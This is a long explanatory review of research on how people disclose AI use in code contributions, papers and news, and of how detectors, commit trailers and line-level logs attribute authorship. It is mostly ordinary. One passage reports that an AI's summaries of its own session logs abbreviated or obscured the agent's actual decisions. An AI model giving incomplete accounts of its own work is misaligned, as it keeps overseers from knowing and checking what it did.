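People often don't disclose their use of AI, even when rules call for it. In most of the software projects and journals studied, fewer than one item in twenty carries a disclosure, although far more people say they use AI. Disclosure is more common where a form or template asks for it. Some software projects tell contributors to remove any line that credits an AI.

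### What the rules ask for

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from outsiders, and many have recently written rules about AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 of these policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. Most came from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Of the policies, 83.3 percent allow contributors to write code with AI, but only 48.8 percent require them to disclose it. Another 4.6 percent explicitly make disclosure optional, and the remaining 46.6 percent don't mention it.

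The policies also differ in what contributors have to disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 122 separate requirements, sometimes several in one policy. The last column of the table shows how the developer of the refund function could meet each one.

| What contributors must disclose | Number of requirements | What the refund developer could write |
|---|---|---|
| How they used AI | 56 | "An assistant wrote the function and its tests, and I fixed the discounts" |
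| The name of the tool | 40 | The assistant's name |
| The extent of AI use | 16 | "Mostly AI-written" |
| The version of the model | 9 | The model's version number |
| The AI-generated code | 1 | "All six tests, and the function except for these two lines" |

A good description would tell the reviewer if one assistant wrote both a function and its tests, but a vague sentence may also satisfy a project's disclosure rules. Actual Budget, for example, requires contributors to disclose AI use only if AI produced a "significant portion" of the work, and it accepts a short note.

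PicoClaw, a project that its developers built largely with AI, has contributors label each change with one of three levels of AI use. A change is "fully AI-generated" if an AI wrote the code and the contributor checked it, "mostly AI-generated" if the contributor also made significant modifications, and "mostly human-written" if the contributor led the work. The refund change would probably count as mostly AI-generated, so the reviewer would not know from the label that a person wrote the two lines with the mistake. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Kornia, another project with three levels, acknowledges this and promises not to penalise contributors over the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated".

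Projects that ask contributors to disclose only "substantial" AI use have to define the term. The Godot game engine project presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial unless someone shows otherwise. A limit like this spares contributors from reporting every small suggestion, but it can miss short changes that matter, such as a single line that sets a 90-day limit on refunds.

By contrast, Requests, a Python library, lets contributors use AI, but they must remove any tag that names it as a co-author and "take full ownership of every line". They could still mention the AI in the pull request description, because the ban covers only the tags, but the rule doesn't require it.

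### How often developers disclose

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched for disclosures of AI use in 11 quantum computing software projects and 8 other scientific projects in Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43 percent of pull requests from the first nine months of 2026 disclosed AI use. The median for the other projects was 4.56 percent.

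The search could find only the AI use that contributors had written down, so these figures are lower bounds, and true use is probably much higher. Li and colleagues also report a survey of the quantum software community, in which 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI tools for quantum tasks. Those tasks include reading papers as well as writing code, so the survey and the count don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is very large.

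A project's high disclosure rate can also come from just a few people. In one project, half of the commits (saved code changes) from 2026 included a disclosure of AI use, but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits.

A larger study, *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), seems to find much more disclosure, but only because it sampled GitHub commits whose messages contained the names of AI tools or phrases such as "AI generated". Of the 14,300 commits analysed, 29.5 percent explicitly credited an AI with the work. Another 64.8 percent only mentioned a tool, as in "add Copilot support", which may describe a new feature of the program rather than how someone wrote it.

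The 29.5 percent is therefore not the share of AI users who disclose. To calculate that share, a researcher would have to count the people who used AI without saying so, whom the search could not find. The researcher would also have to remove the commits that were only about AI tools. For the same reason, Kraishan's finding that 95 percent of the commits mention AI doesn't show that 95 percent of developers use it.

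Commits that mentioned Claude explicitly credited the AI 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for GitHub Copilot. Kraishan suggests that a culture of openness has grown up around Claude. A simpler explanation is that some coding agents add a credit line automatically unless the user turns this off, so some of the credits may reflect a default setting rather than a choice to disclose. The spread of such agents could also explain much of the rise in the share of explicit credits, from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40 percent in late 2025.

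Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, compared three years of a Cornell Tech course in which students build interactive devices and document them in online project folders. The instructors permitted AI but required students to cite it, as they would cite borrowed code.

| Autumn term | Active project folders | Named an AI tool | Credited an AI with a specific contribution |
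|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58 | 0% | 0% |
| 2023 | 47 | 36% | 23% |
| 2025 | 60 | 66% | 42% |

Parreira and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because students who used AI without naming it aren't counted. In their earlier interviews with the 2023 class, every group had used AI, mostly for more than it disclosed. But the middle column could overstate disclosure, because some students built devices containing AI models and could name a model as a component without saying who wrote the code. The last column avoids this problem, because a person checked each sentence that credited an AI with part of the work.

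Even those sentences varied a lot in detail. One student reported giving Claude some code and asking for help setting it up. Another wrote that Gemini had assisted with ideas, written content and "parts of the code development", but didn't say which parts. Some of the vagueness may be honest, since people often forget which ideas and sentences came from an AI.

### Papers and news articles

Disclosure is also rare in most academic journals. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), He and Bu found that about 70 percent of the journals they analysed had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1 percent of the papers they examined from 2023 onwards disclosed any use. In engineering, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that the share of articles with a disclosure about AI use on their text rose from 1.1 percent in 2024 to 3.7 percent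 in 2025. Most of these articles came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript.

When authors are asked directly, the rate can be much higher. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference that also required its reviewers to disclose AI use. The figure was 40 percent at EMNLP, a language-processing conference where authors answer a checklist. The software projects follow a similar pattern. All eight scientific Python projects ask contributors about AI in the pull request form, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do.

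These comparisons don't prove that asking causes disclosure. Researchers who study AI may use it more than engineers do and worry less about admitting it. The two groups of software projects also differ in many ways besides their forms. A question on a form plausibly helps, because people who read it have to decide whether to answer honestly and can't simply forget to disclose. But asking is not enough by itself, since the median Python project asks everyone and gets a disclosure on fewer than one pull request in twenty.

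Some of the statements people make on disclosure forms are also uninformative. The same disclosure appeared in 95 ICLR submissions, stating that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves and took full responsibility for the text. This may have been true of many of them, but the authors had evidently copied a standard paragraph instead of describing what they did.

People may also disclose AI use more readily when it sounds harmless. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that researchers seemed more likely to report copyediting than text generation. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared economists' disclosures with the results of an AI-text detector and found that those who disclose AI use mostly report using it on their data or code. About one in eight papers whose prose the detector flagged disclosed any AI use, and only about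 one in seven papers with a disclosure had flagged prose. An editor therefore can't rely on the presence or absence of a disclosure to tell whether an AI wrote the text.

Few publications flagged by AI detectors disclose AI use, and detector errors can't easily explain why. In *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal with a disclosure policy, a detector flagged 11.2 percent of publications as of March 2025, but only a small number of authors acknowledged using AI. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that the same detector had flagged at most 2.2 percent in any month before AI writing tools became popular. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), researchers read 100 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged and found five disclosures.

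### Why some projects forbid crediting an AI

Many projects now keep files of standing instructions that coding agents read before they start work. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) took a census of 22,854 popular, active projects in October 2026 and found such files in 26.3 percent of them. Most of these files contain no rule about crediting AI. The table shows the rules on crediting AI in the rest, as a share of the files that have any rules on commit messages or on pull-request descriptions.

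| Where the credit would appear | Files that require it | Files that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Pull-request description | 5.7% | 1.9% |

Rules for disclosing AI use in the description and rules for keeping it out of the permanent history mostly come from different projects, so few projects seem to have chosen to do both. The percentages are approximate. An AI model sorted the rules into categories, and Zarzycki, who checked a small sample by hand, often disagreed with the models about a rule's topic.

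About three quarters of the instructions in these files come without a reason, so the motives for a ban have to be inferred from the policies that projects write for people. The main motive is responsibility. A co-author normally shares responsibility for a piece of work, but an AI can't be held responsible, so naming it beside the contributor could suggest that the contributor isn't responsible for some of the lines. Hora and colleagues found one project that had revised its policy to discourage people from listing AI agents as authors, and they classed the change as a way of enforcing human accountability.

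Another objection is that a credit line advertises a commercial product. The developers of Linux, the operating system, removed a requirement to name the AI model in commit messages to avoid "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Others think AI use isn't worth reporting. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes two such policies. The policy of ClickHouse, a database project, compares AI to a keyboard, and the developers of goose, an AI agent, write that they would find it odd if contributors had *not* used AI.

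People are responsible for the work they do with AI, but that doesn't justify hiding the AI. A lawyer who signs a brief is fully responsible for it whether or not the judge knows that a chatbot found the cases. At RustPython, a project that rewrites Python in another programming language, contributors who use AI must name the agent and the model in an "Assisted-by" line rather than a "Co-authored-by" line. This way, a person remains the only author and the reviewer still knows about the AI.

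If the refund developer's shop had a ban without any such substitute, the reviewer would have no record that the same assistant wrote the function and its tests. Researchers who count credit lines would also find less AI use there than at a competitor whose programmers used AI just as much.

### What people risk by disclosing

People who disclose AI use risk losing trust, credit and sometimes pay, even when their work is good. In open-source projects, they may also lose the chance of a proper review by the maintainers, who run the project. Hora and colleagues counted 91 rules that let maintainers close poor AI-made pull requests with little or no review, and 39 that let them ban or block the contributor. At Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, maintainers close pull requests from newcomers if an AI generated most of the content with little human input. Newcomers who admit this will probably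 be turned away, but they might get a review if they don't disclose it.

Embarrassment can also discourage disclosure. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent said that AI had helped them clarify their thinking, but that they would have to be careful about disclosing it: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Others would tell their colleagues but not their clients. So someone can feel that the work is fully their own, and be ready to defend it, but still hide that they used AI.

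People who disclose their use of AI lose more when others who use it stay silent. Suppose ten equally good reporters want a promotion, and eight of them draft their articles with AI. If only one of the eight says so, an editor who thinks less of AI-assisted work will rank her last, behind seven colleagues who work the same way. If all eight said so, she would tie with those seven and rank behind only the two who wrote without AI. The editor might also stop holding AI use against anyone after learning that most of the newsroom's good articles began as AI drafts.

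Ye describes a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide how they work and see only the finished work of others. Ye's main example comes from interviews that Xiao, Hu and colleagues conducted with managers, editors and journalists in Chinese newsrooms. By Ye's account, the journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but mostly in private. They were often reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think they were lazy, careless about editing or less credible as professionals.

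Interviews like these can explain why people hide their AI use, but they don't show how many do. They also come from one country, but research among Polish journalists in early 2025 points in a similar direction. *Shadow AI in Journalism* concludes that a lack of editorial policies and precise rules, combined with ambivalent attitudes towards AI, encourages hidden use.

The secrecy harms the newsroom as well as its readers. Editors can't discuss which uses of AI are safe if nobody admits to any, and they can't check a translated quotation more carefully if they don't know an AI translated it. Ye therefore wants organisations to let people disclose AI use without automatically losing credit.

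Punishing people who are caught is the obvious alternative. From a purely selfish point of view, disclosing pays only if

*L* < *p* × *F*,

where *L* is what a person loses by disclosing, *p* is the chance that someone would discover the hidden use, and *F* is the penalty. If disclosing costs someone 10 points of reputation and only one hidden use in 20 comes to light, the penalty has to be worth more than 200 points. Many people are honest without any such calculation, but it shows why a rule that nobody can check needs either very harsh penalties or a small cost of disclosure.

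Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, promises not to penalise disclosed AI use but rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect that a contributor has hidden it. The promise makes disclosure less risky. But the developers researchers tested could not tell AI code from human code at all, so maintainers may also reject work from people who wrote every line themselves.

### Whether disclosed code meets more scrutiny

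Developers may lose less by disclosing AI use than they fear. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests in which a commit explicitly credited an AI with 2,897 in which a commit only mentioned an AI tool. Those with an explicit credit received more comments on average (3.68 compared with 3.05), and a larger share of those comments were questions (38 percent compared with 31 percent). The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly. Comments on the pull requests with an explicit credit were slightly more negative in tone, but the tone was close to neutral in both groups.

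The comparison doesn't show what those developers would have faced if they had hidden the AI, because many of the pull requests in the other group also told reviewers about AI or were about adding an AI feature to the program. Discussion also varied by tool. Pull requests that mentioned Claude received relatively little, although they credited the AI most often. Kraishan also didn't compare how often maintainers accepted the code, which is what a contributor cares about most.

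Disclosure may also be meant to prompt a few more questions. At OpenClaw, a project that welcomes AI-made pull requests, the maintainers ask for transparency so that reviewers know what to look for. If reviewers find errors by asking more questions, the contributor loses a little time and the project gets better code. Beyond that, the contributor is worse off only if reviewers ask out of prejudice, and counting the questions doesn't show why they were asked.

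The results still suggest that disclosing AI use does not usually provoke hostility. Most reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they trusted AI pull requests less and demanded more evidence, but the public discussions that Kraishan analysed were mostly calm. However, developers who expected a bad reception may have kept quiet, which would leave mainly the safer disclosures in the sample.

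### The EU's rule for published text

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. This has applied since 2 August 2026 (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). The duty doesn't normally cover a pull request or a confidential peer review, because nobody publishes those to inform the public.

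Some reports, such as BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, give a later date of 2 December 2026 for the start of duties to mark AI output. These duties probably concern the machine-readable marks that AI companies must build into their systems' output, not the labels that publishers show to readers. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) also gives August as the start date for both providers and users of AI systems.

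The duty to label has a broad exception. A publisher needs no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editors check every article probably qualifies, but a website that publishes AI articles unread doesn't, even if it names an editor.

There is a good case for this exception, because it gives publishers a reason to check AI text and take responsibility for it. That protects readers from errors better than a label on an unchecked article would. The exception also avoids the problem of deciding how much AI help makes an article "AI-generated". But readers who want to know whether AI was used may not be told. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8 percent wanted journalists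 to disclose their use of AI. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* points out that readers also trust publishers less when they disclose it, so publishers have little reason to volunteer it.

The exception also depends on editors who may not know they are reviewing AI-written text. If a reporter secretly drafts an article with AI, the editor might assume the reporter wrote it and trust quotations that the AI invented. The newspaper could probably still publish the article without a label, because a person reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

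## Can software or records show who did what?

Software can try to infer from the finished work who wrote each part, or it can record the work as people make it. Detectors don't need the author's help, but current ones make too many mistakes on single sentences and on code for reviewers to rely on them. Records are more accurate about the work they cover, but they miss text that people paste in from elsewhere, and the people who keep the records can often edit them.

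### How a detector labels single words

An AI-text detector usually gives a whole document one label or score. To mark individual words, its developers need training examples in which they know what the AI changed. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, used texts that a person had written and an AI had then edited. Their method works as follows:

1. The software compares the two versions and sorts every word of the edited text into kept, replaced or inserted.
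2. It gives kept words a score of 0 and inserted words a score of 1. A replaced word scores between 0 and 1, and the score is higher if its meaning is further from the original word's.
3. A language model learns to predict, from the edited text alone, how likely it is that an AI changed each word and how large the change was.
4. After training, the detector no longer needs the original. It multiplies the two predictions to score each word of a new text.

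The score for a whole document is

S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words that the AI changed and M is the average size of those changes. If an AI lightly adjusts half the words, S might be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it completely rewrites a tenth of them, S is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 as well. The rewritten tenth could contain a new argument, so a reviewer would want to distinguish these cases, and the word scores make that possible.

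The detector scores a word that an AI changed higher than one the AI left alone 88.5 percent of the time. It is much worse at judging how large a change was. It also can't mark deletions, such as an AI dropping "with a receipt" from a shop's returns policy, because the deleted words are no longer in the text.

The detector's score for a sentence can also change because someone edited a different one. When professional writers edited AI-written passages, the scores fell on average by 0.309 in the parts they had changed and by 0.106 in the parts they hadn't.

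### Results on mixed text

Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-text detectors on a collection called OpAI-Bench in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection*. To build the collection, they had an AI edit each of 15,722 human-written documents in eight stages. The AI had rewritten 15 percent of the sentences after the first stage, 50 percent after the fourth and all of them after the eighth. It polished, paraphrased, restyled, shortened or expanded them, depending on the stage.

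One detector was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model that the researchers asked to judge each sentence. Humans wrote every sentence in the original documents, so the model's error rate there is its false positive rate. Every sentence in the final versions counts as AI, so the model's accuracy there is the share of AI sentences it caught.

| Kind of text | Human sentences wrongly flagged in the originals | Accuracy when half the sentences are AI-edited | AI-edited sentences caught in the final versions |
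|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 8.8% | 62.9% | 64.3% |
| Government reports | 3.6% | 47.8% | 30.7% |
| News articles | 8.1% | 51.2% | 27.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 46.8% | 49.8% | 71.7% |

For three of the four kinds of text, Claude Haiku did about as well as a coin toss on the half-edited versions. Bsharat and colleagues conclude that versions in the middle of the editing range are often harder than those at either end. The essays and abstracts fit this pattern, but for reports and news, the model did worst on the fully edited versions. Several detectors that weren't trained on the collection also did worst there.

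How well detectors work depends on the kind of editing as well as the amount. Many did badly at the fourth stage, in which the AI shortened sentences. In separate tests with equal shares of AI-edited sentences, shortened sentences were generally harder to detect than expanded ones, presumably because shortening adds few new words. Detectors trained on OpAI-Bench gave steadier results, but a reviewer's documents will rarely resemble the training data so closely.

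Commercial detectors did better than freely available ones on texts that Dycke and colleagues recorded as people wrote them with an AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged 18.1 percent of the human sentences and Pangram flagged 33.5 percent. The eight free detectors flagged at least 89 percent, which makes them useless for this purpose. The rates for GPTZero and Pangram probably overstate how often they would wrongly flag a person's own writing, because a sentence counted as human if fewer than half its words were the AI's, so the AI had contributed to some of the flagged sentences. The researchers also counted it as an error when GPTZero gave no verdict on a sentence.

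Even the commercial detectors did poorly when Dycke and colleagues tested them against a rule that an instructor might use, which counted an AI sentence as a violation only if it answered the prompt directly or contained a key idea or argument. Researchers often measure detectors by F1, which combines the share of AI items caught with the share of flags that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The detectors respond to wording, regardless of who had the idea, and GPTZero's F1 fell from 87 for AI sentences in general to 45 for AI sentences that broke the rule.

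### How often a flag is right

A detector's flags, like a skilled reader's, are less reliable when AI text is rare. If an AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 sentences in a report, a detector that flags 70 percent of AI sentences and 5 percent of human ones would flag 70 AI sentences and 45 human ones. Of its 115 flags, 61 percent would be correct.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

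where *p* is the share of sentences by AI, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate. The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes:

| AI sentences in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | about 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 500 | 350 | 25 | 93% |

A reviewer who doesn't know how much of the report is AI-written therefore can't tell how much to trust a flag. The hypothetical detector is better than some real ones. With Claude Haiku's error rates on student essays, only about 45 percent of the flags would be right if AI had written a tenth of the sentences.

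The problem gets worse if someone treats one flagged sentence as evidence against a whole document. If the detector wrongly flags each human sentence 5 percent of the time, independently, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in an entirely human essay of 40 sentences is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

An instructor who questioned every student with a flagged sentence would question nearly all the honest ones. Bao and colleagues warn against basing misconduct decisions on their detector alone.

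### Detecting AI code

Detectors of AI-written code often fail on kinds of programs that were not in their training data. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on solutions to programming problems in three languages and tested them on about a million samples. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories, human and AI.

| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
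|---|---|
| Familiar kind of program, familiar language | 63 |
| Familiar kind of program, new language | 42 |
| New kind of program, familiar language | 20 |
| New kind of program, new language | 21 |

Every trained detector scored lower on the whole test than random guessing, which would have scored about 46. The detectors had learned features of programming exercises, such as standard opening lines, that meant something different in research code and general-purpose software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had no special training for the task but scored 62 on a sample of the test when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

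Mixed code was even harder to identify. In another test, the detectors had to label code as human-written, AI-written, hybrid, or AI-written but designed to look human. The hybrid samples were mostly programs that a person had written and an AI had rewritten or completed. The best detector labelled only 39.1 percent of them hybrid and 58.1 percent fully AI. It also mislabelled 23 percent of the human code.

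A developer who had an AI tidy up her program would therefore probably look as if she hadn't written any of it. Even a correct "hybrid" label would apply to the whole sample. The reviewer of the refund function would learn that a person and an AI had both contributed, but the label wouldn't identify the two lines with the discount mistake.

### When a sentence has no single author

A better detector would not solve every problem, because after several rounds of editing there may be no single right answer for it to find. Suppose the shop's developer writes on the returns page:

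"You can return items within 90 days."

An AI revises this to "You can return most items for a refund within 90 days of purchase." The developer then changes 90 to 30.

In OpAI-Bench, the sentence would count as AI from the moment the AI rewrote it. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the human label on words that survive from the original and labels a sentence according to the majority of its words. Seven of the thirteen words in the AI's version were already in the developer's, so the sentence would count as human. MixDetect would ideally mark the other six words, or 46 percent. A history that credits the last editor would attribute the sentence to the developer.

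None of these answers is wrong, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the point at which editing changes authorship is subjective. But a reviewer who sees only the "human" label could miss that the AI added the word "most". That word is the AI's most important contribution, because it means the shop no longer accepts every return. A complete editing history would show who added it and who chose 30 days, so nobody would have to name a single author for the sentence.

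### Commit trailers

Programmers already keep a history of their commits in a system called Git. Coding assistants can mark their work by adding a "Co-Authored-By" line, called a commit trailer, to a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes two less common forms, in which the agent is listed as the commit's author or adds a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

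A trailer records that a tool took part in a commit, but not which lines it wrote. Trailers are more useful when the developer commits often. If she commits the refund function as the assistant wrote it and then commits her repair separately, the history will show which two lines she changed. If she commits everything together, one trailer will cover both the assistant's code and her repair.

Many commits by AI have no trailer. In a project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI sessions produced all 2,778 commits, but only 788 of them (28.4 percent) carry any sign of AI in the trailer or the author's name. Early on, the agents committed under the accounts of the people running them. Anyone who relied on the markers would attribute 72 percent of the commits to people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds a similar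 gap for GitHub Copilot, the most widely adopted agent in that study, which is nearly invisible in commit histories.

Trailers can also disappear when a project accepts the code. Maintainers often combine all the commits in a pull request into one, and whoever does this can rewrite the combined commit's message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that researchers who search a project's final history can find only the markers that survived.

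Anyone can also write a false trailer, because Git doesn't check whether the named co-author took part. A contributor who wants to hide AI use can turn the trailers off or delete them. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a pull request that changed 95 files in a media player and added 8,770 lines, with no sign of an agent. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. They may well have been right, but nobody could tell from the commit history.

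Missing trailers matter less in research on large groups. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, used 7.8 million commits with Claude trailers to estimate when developers began using Claude Code. They treat the first trailer as a slightly late sign of first use and can allow for the delay in their calculations. A reviewer with only one pull request can't make such a correction.

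Projects could require a trailer on every commit, which would make a missing one more informative. In a course described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), an "Agent" line could name a tool or say "none". This distinguishes students who said they worked without AI from those who said nothing. Someone who used AI could still write "none", but they would have to make a false statement rather than just leave the line out.

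### Line-level logs

Newer tools record where each line of code came from. *Tracybot* (2026) presents a system that connects to the coding agents on a developer's computer and saves snapshots of the code as the agents work. To label a file, the system follows each line through these snapshots, filters out the developer's own changes, and links the remaining AI lines to the tasks that produced them. The developer can open an "AI Blame" view, which highlights the AI's lines, and click one to see its origin. If several tasks changed a line, the view shows the latest first and keeps the others.

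For the refund function, such a log would show the reviewer that the developer wrote the two repaired lines. Clicking on the 90-day limit would bring up the request that led to it, which included no time limit, so the reviewer would have good reason to ask about the limit.

Other projects are building similar records. According to *Lore* (2026), the git-ai project links every AI-written line to the agent, the model and the full conversation. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists Agent Trace, a format for line-level authorship published in January 2026. A common format could let a reviewer read one tool's records in another.

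These logs can identify AI work only if they are connected to the tool that produced it. If the developer copies a function from a chatbot in her web browser or retypes an AI suggestion, a log of her coding agents will probably record the code as her own typing.

Merging can also separate the log from the code. Tracybot stores its records in Git notes, which are attached to a commit without being part of it. Git doesn't normally send notes when a developer shares code, and combining several commits creates a new one without the old notes unless a tool copies them. Anyone with sufficient access can also edit a note later, and the commit won't show the change because Git calculates its identifier from the commit's contents, which don't include the note.

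Even a complete log may be too long to read. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that an AI's summaries of its own session logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decisions. The paper suggests instructing agents to preserve important decisions and prompts.

The clearest demand for these logs comes from programmers who want to check their own work. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), programmers said they had trouble telling AI code from code they had written by hand. One wanted to see which sections the AI had generated and from which prompts. The programmers disagreed about whether a history of the AI's involvement would change how they reviewed code.

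### Writing histories

Writers can keep similar records. HaLLMark, a writing tool from 2024, records a writer's exchanges with a language model and displays them alongside the text. DraftMarks, a more recent tool for readers, shows traces of how the finished text was written, such as eraser crumbs where the writer revised heavily. CoTrace, which analyzes who shaped the goals of a piece of work, also requires a saved copy of the conversation.

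Dycke and colleagues built an editor that saved every insertion and deletion, every request to the AI and every response. From this record, they could label each word by its source and look up the prompt behind any word the AI had supplied. Unlike the final text, the record could show that a person wrote a sentence, had the AI revise it, and then restored part of the original.

Pasting was the main gap, because the editor recorded that text had come from outside but not who had written it. The researchers therefore discarded every text with an outside paste of more than 60 characters, which left 362 of the 452 texts. The rule was deliberately strict, and some of the pastes may have been innocent quotations or notes. But an instructor can't discard a fifth of the class's essays, and would have to ask those students where the text came from.

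A writer can also avoid pasting by retyping a chatbot's answer from another screen. The document's history would then show someone typing the sentences one by one, perhaps with suspiciously few corrections. Some standards for recording the history of digital files use cryptographic signatures, which can show whether anyone altered a record after it was made, but not whether the writer copied the words from another device.

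### What creators thought of their own records

People can disagree about credit even when they accept that a record is accurate. *Who Shaped What?* reports an experiment from October 2026 in which 20 people at a software company edited photographs with an AI. The AI could suggest changes to parts of the image, which participants could accept, reject or discuss. Participants could also select an area and describe their own change. They then circled the parts of the image that were mainly their own creative decisions, mainly the AI's, or shared. They saw a heat map of the recorded activity only after they had done this.

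The heat map scored each region by adding up the participant's chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and acceptances. It then coloured the regions by rank, so if there were only two, with scores of 6 and 7, they would appear at opposite ends of the scale. The software automatically gave the highest score to areas that participants had selected themselves.

The record helped six participants reconsider a contribution they had overlooked or where an idea had come from. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's, but decided the work was shared after being reminded of their own specific opinions about how the buildings should look.

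But remembering more didn't always change participants' minds. Another participant recalled a forgotten request about a road but still attributed the road to the AI, because they had argued with the AI repeatedly and then given up. The log counted those failed attempts as activity. Eleven participants also distinguished between asking for something and deciding what it looked like. One had wanted zombies in the picture, but no particular kind, and thought the heat map gave them too much credit for the zombies.

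Some of these disagreements were specific to this heat map. The researchers had described its colours as showing human and AI creative effort, but it measured only activity. The record also left out the last step, in which the AI blended all the edits and could change the lighting of the whole picture. The study still gives a good reason to show the events themselves rather than a percentage of credit, and to let creators add their own explanations.

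### Where to put a label

A label is useful only if the reviewer sees it while deciding. A trailer is in the commit message, which someone reading the changed lines may never open. Tracybot's AI Blame view is a separate tab in the developer's editor, so a colleague who reviews the code on a website would have to open the project in that editor to use it. A mark beside the line is harder to miss, but the reviewer may still overlook or forget it, as most readers of the labelled nutrition text apparently did.

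How detailed the labels should be depends on what the reviewer wants to know. One label for a whole pull request is enough to suggest that its code and tests may share a mistake. Labels on individual lines can identify the repaired discount code. In prose, very fine labels quickly become unreadable. If the texts that Dycke and colleagues collected were coloured by author, the colour would change roughly every 20 words.

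Labels also become less useful when nearly everything has one. If an AI wrote 400 of the 500 lines in a change, a reviewer who reads only the marked lines closely saves just a fifth of the work. People who see a mark on almost every line will probably stop noticing it, as they do with constant warnings. Jarmak similarly says that extra confirmation steps use up reviewers' patience if they appear everywhere.

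At a company where AI writes most of the code, marking exceptions may make more sense. For the refund function, the mark "changed after the tests were written" would be more useful than an "AI" label on the rest of the code. A mark on any rule that appears in the code but in none of the developer's requests would also be more useful, and it would identify the 90-day limit. A log could supply the first mark directly. The second would need software or a person to compare the code with the requests, and that comparison could also be wrong.

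### What a log reveals about its author

A record detailed enough to show who wrote each line also reveals a lot about the person. It may contain abandoned arguments, embarrassing first drafts and questions that someone would ask a chatbot but not a manager. A lawyer's prompts could include a client's secrets, and a peer reviewer's could quote an unpublished paper. Even ordinary commit histories reveal people's habits. Parreira and colleagues could tell from timestamps which commits students had made at weekends.

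Employers could use the same data to measure how fast people type or how often they ask for help. Staff who expect this may use AI on a private device, which would make the record less complete and put confidential material at greater risk. Students who had done nothing wrong might feel they had to avoid long pauses or drafting on paper so that the log would not look suspicious.

Collecting less would reduce these problems. A code reviewer may need the prompt behind one line but not the whole conversation. Authors could keep the full history themselves and show it only if someone disputes their work. That protects their privacy but lets them edit the record first. To guard against this, they could deposit a digital fingerprint of the history with the journal or university when they submit the work. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the author later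 changed the history. It would not expose changes made before the deposit.

Whether a log is worth this drawback depends on what is at stake. A university that wants to know whether a student can write an essay could ask the student to discuss their essay, which takes time but requires no surveillance. For software that controls dangerous equipment, people may reasonably accept detailed records of the work, because investigators might need them after an accident.

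### Origin and checking

Even a perfect record of who did what can't show whether anyone checked the work. Tracybot can turn an AI task into a "decision record", a short document that explains a design choice. The software marks the record "proposed" until the developer commits the code, and then "accepted". But developers sometimes commit code just to save it, so "accepted" doesn't mean that a person considered the decision and agreed with it.

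Some industries require evidence that work was checked as well as evidence of who wrote it. *Bridging the Gap* concerns software developed under a nuclear quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. It treats the person directing the AI as the author, however much code the AI writes, so someone else must do the checking. A useful record of that check would name the checker, the version of the code and the tests they ran.

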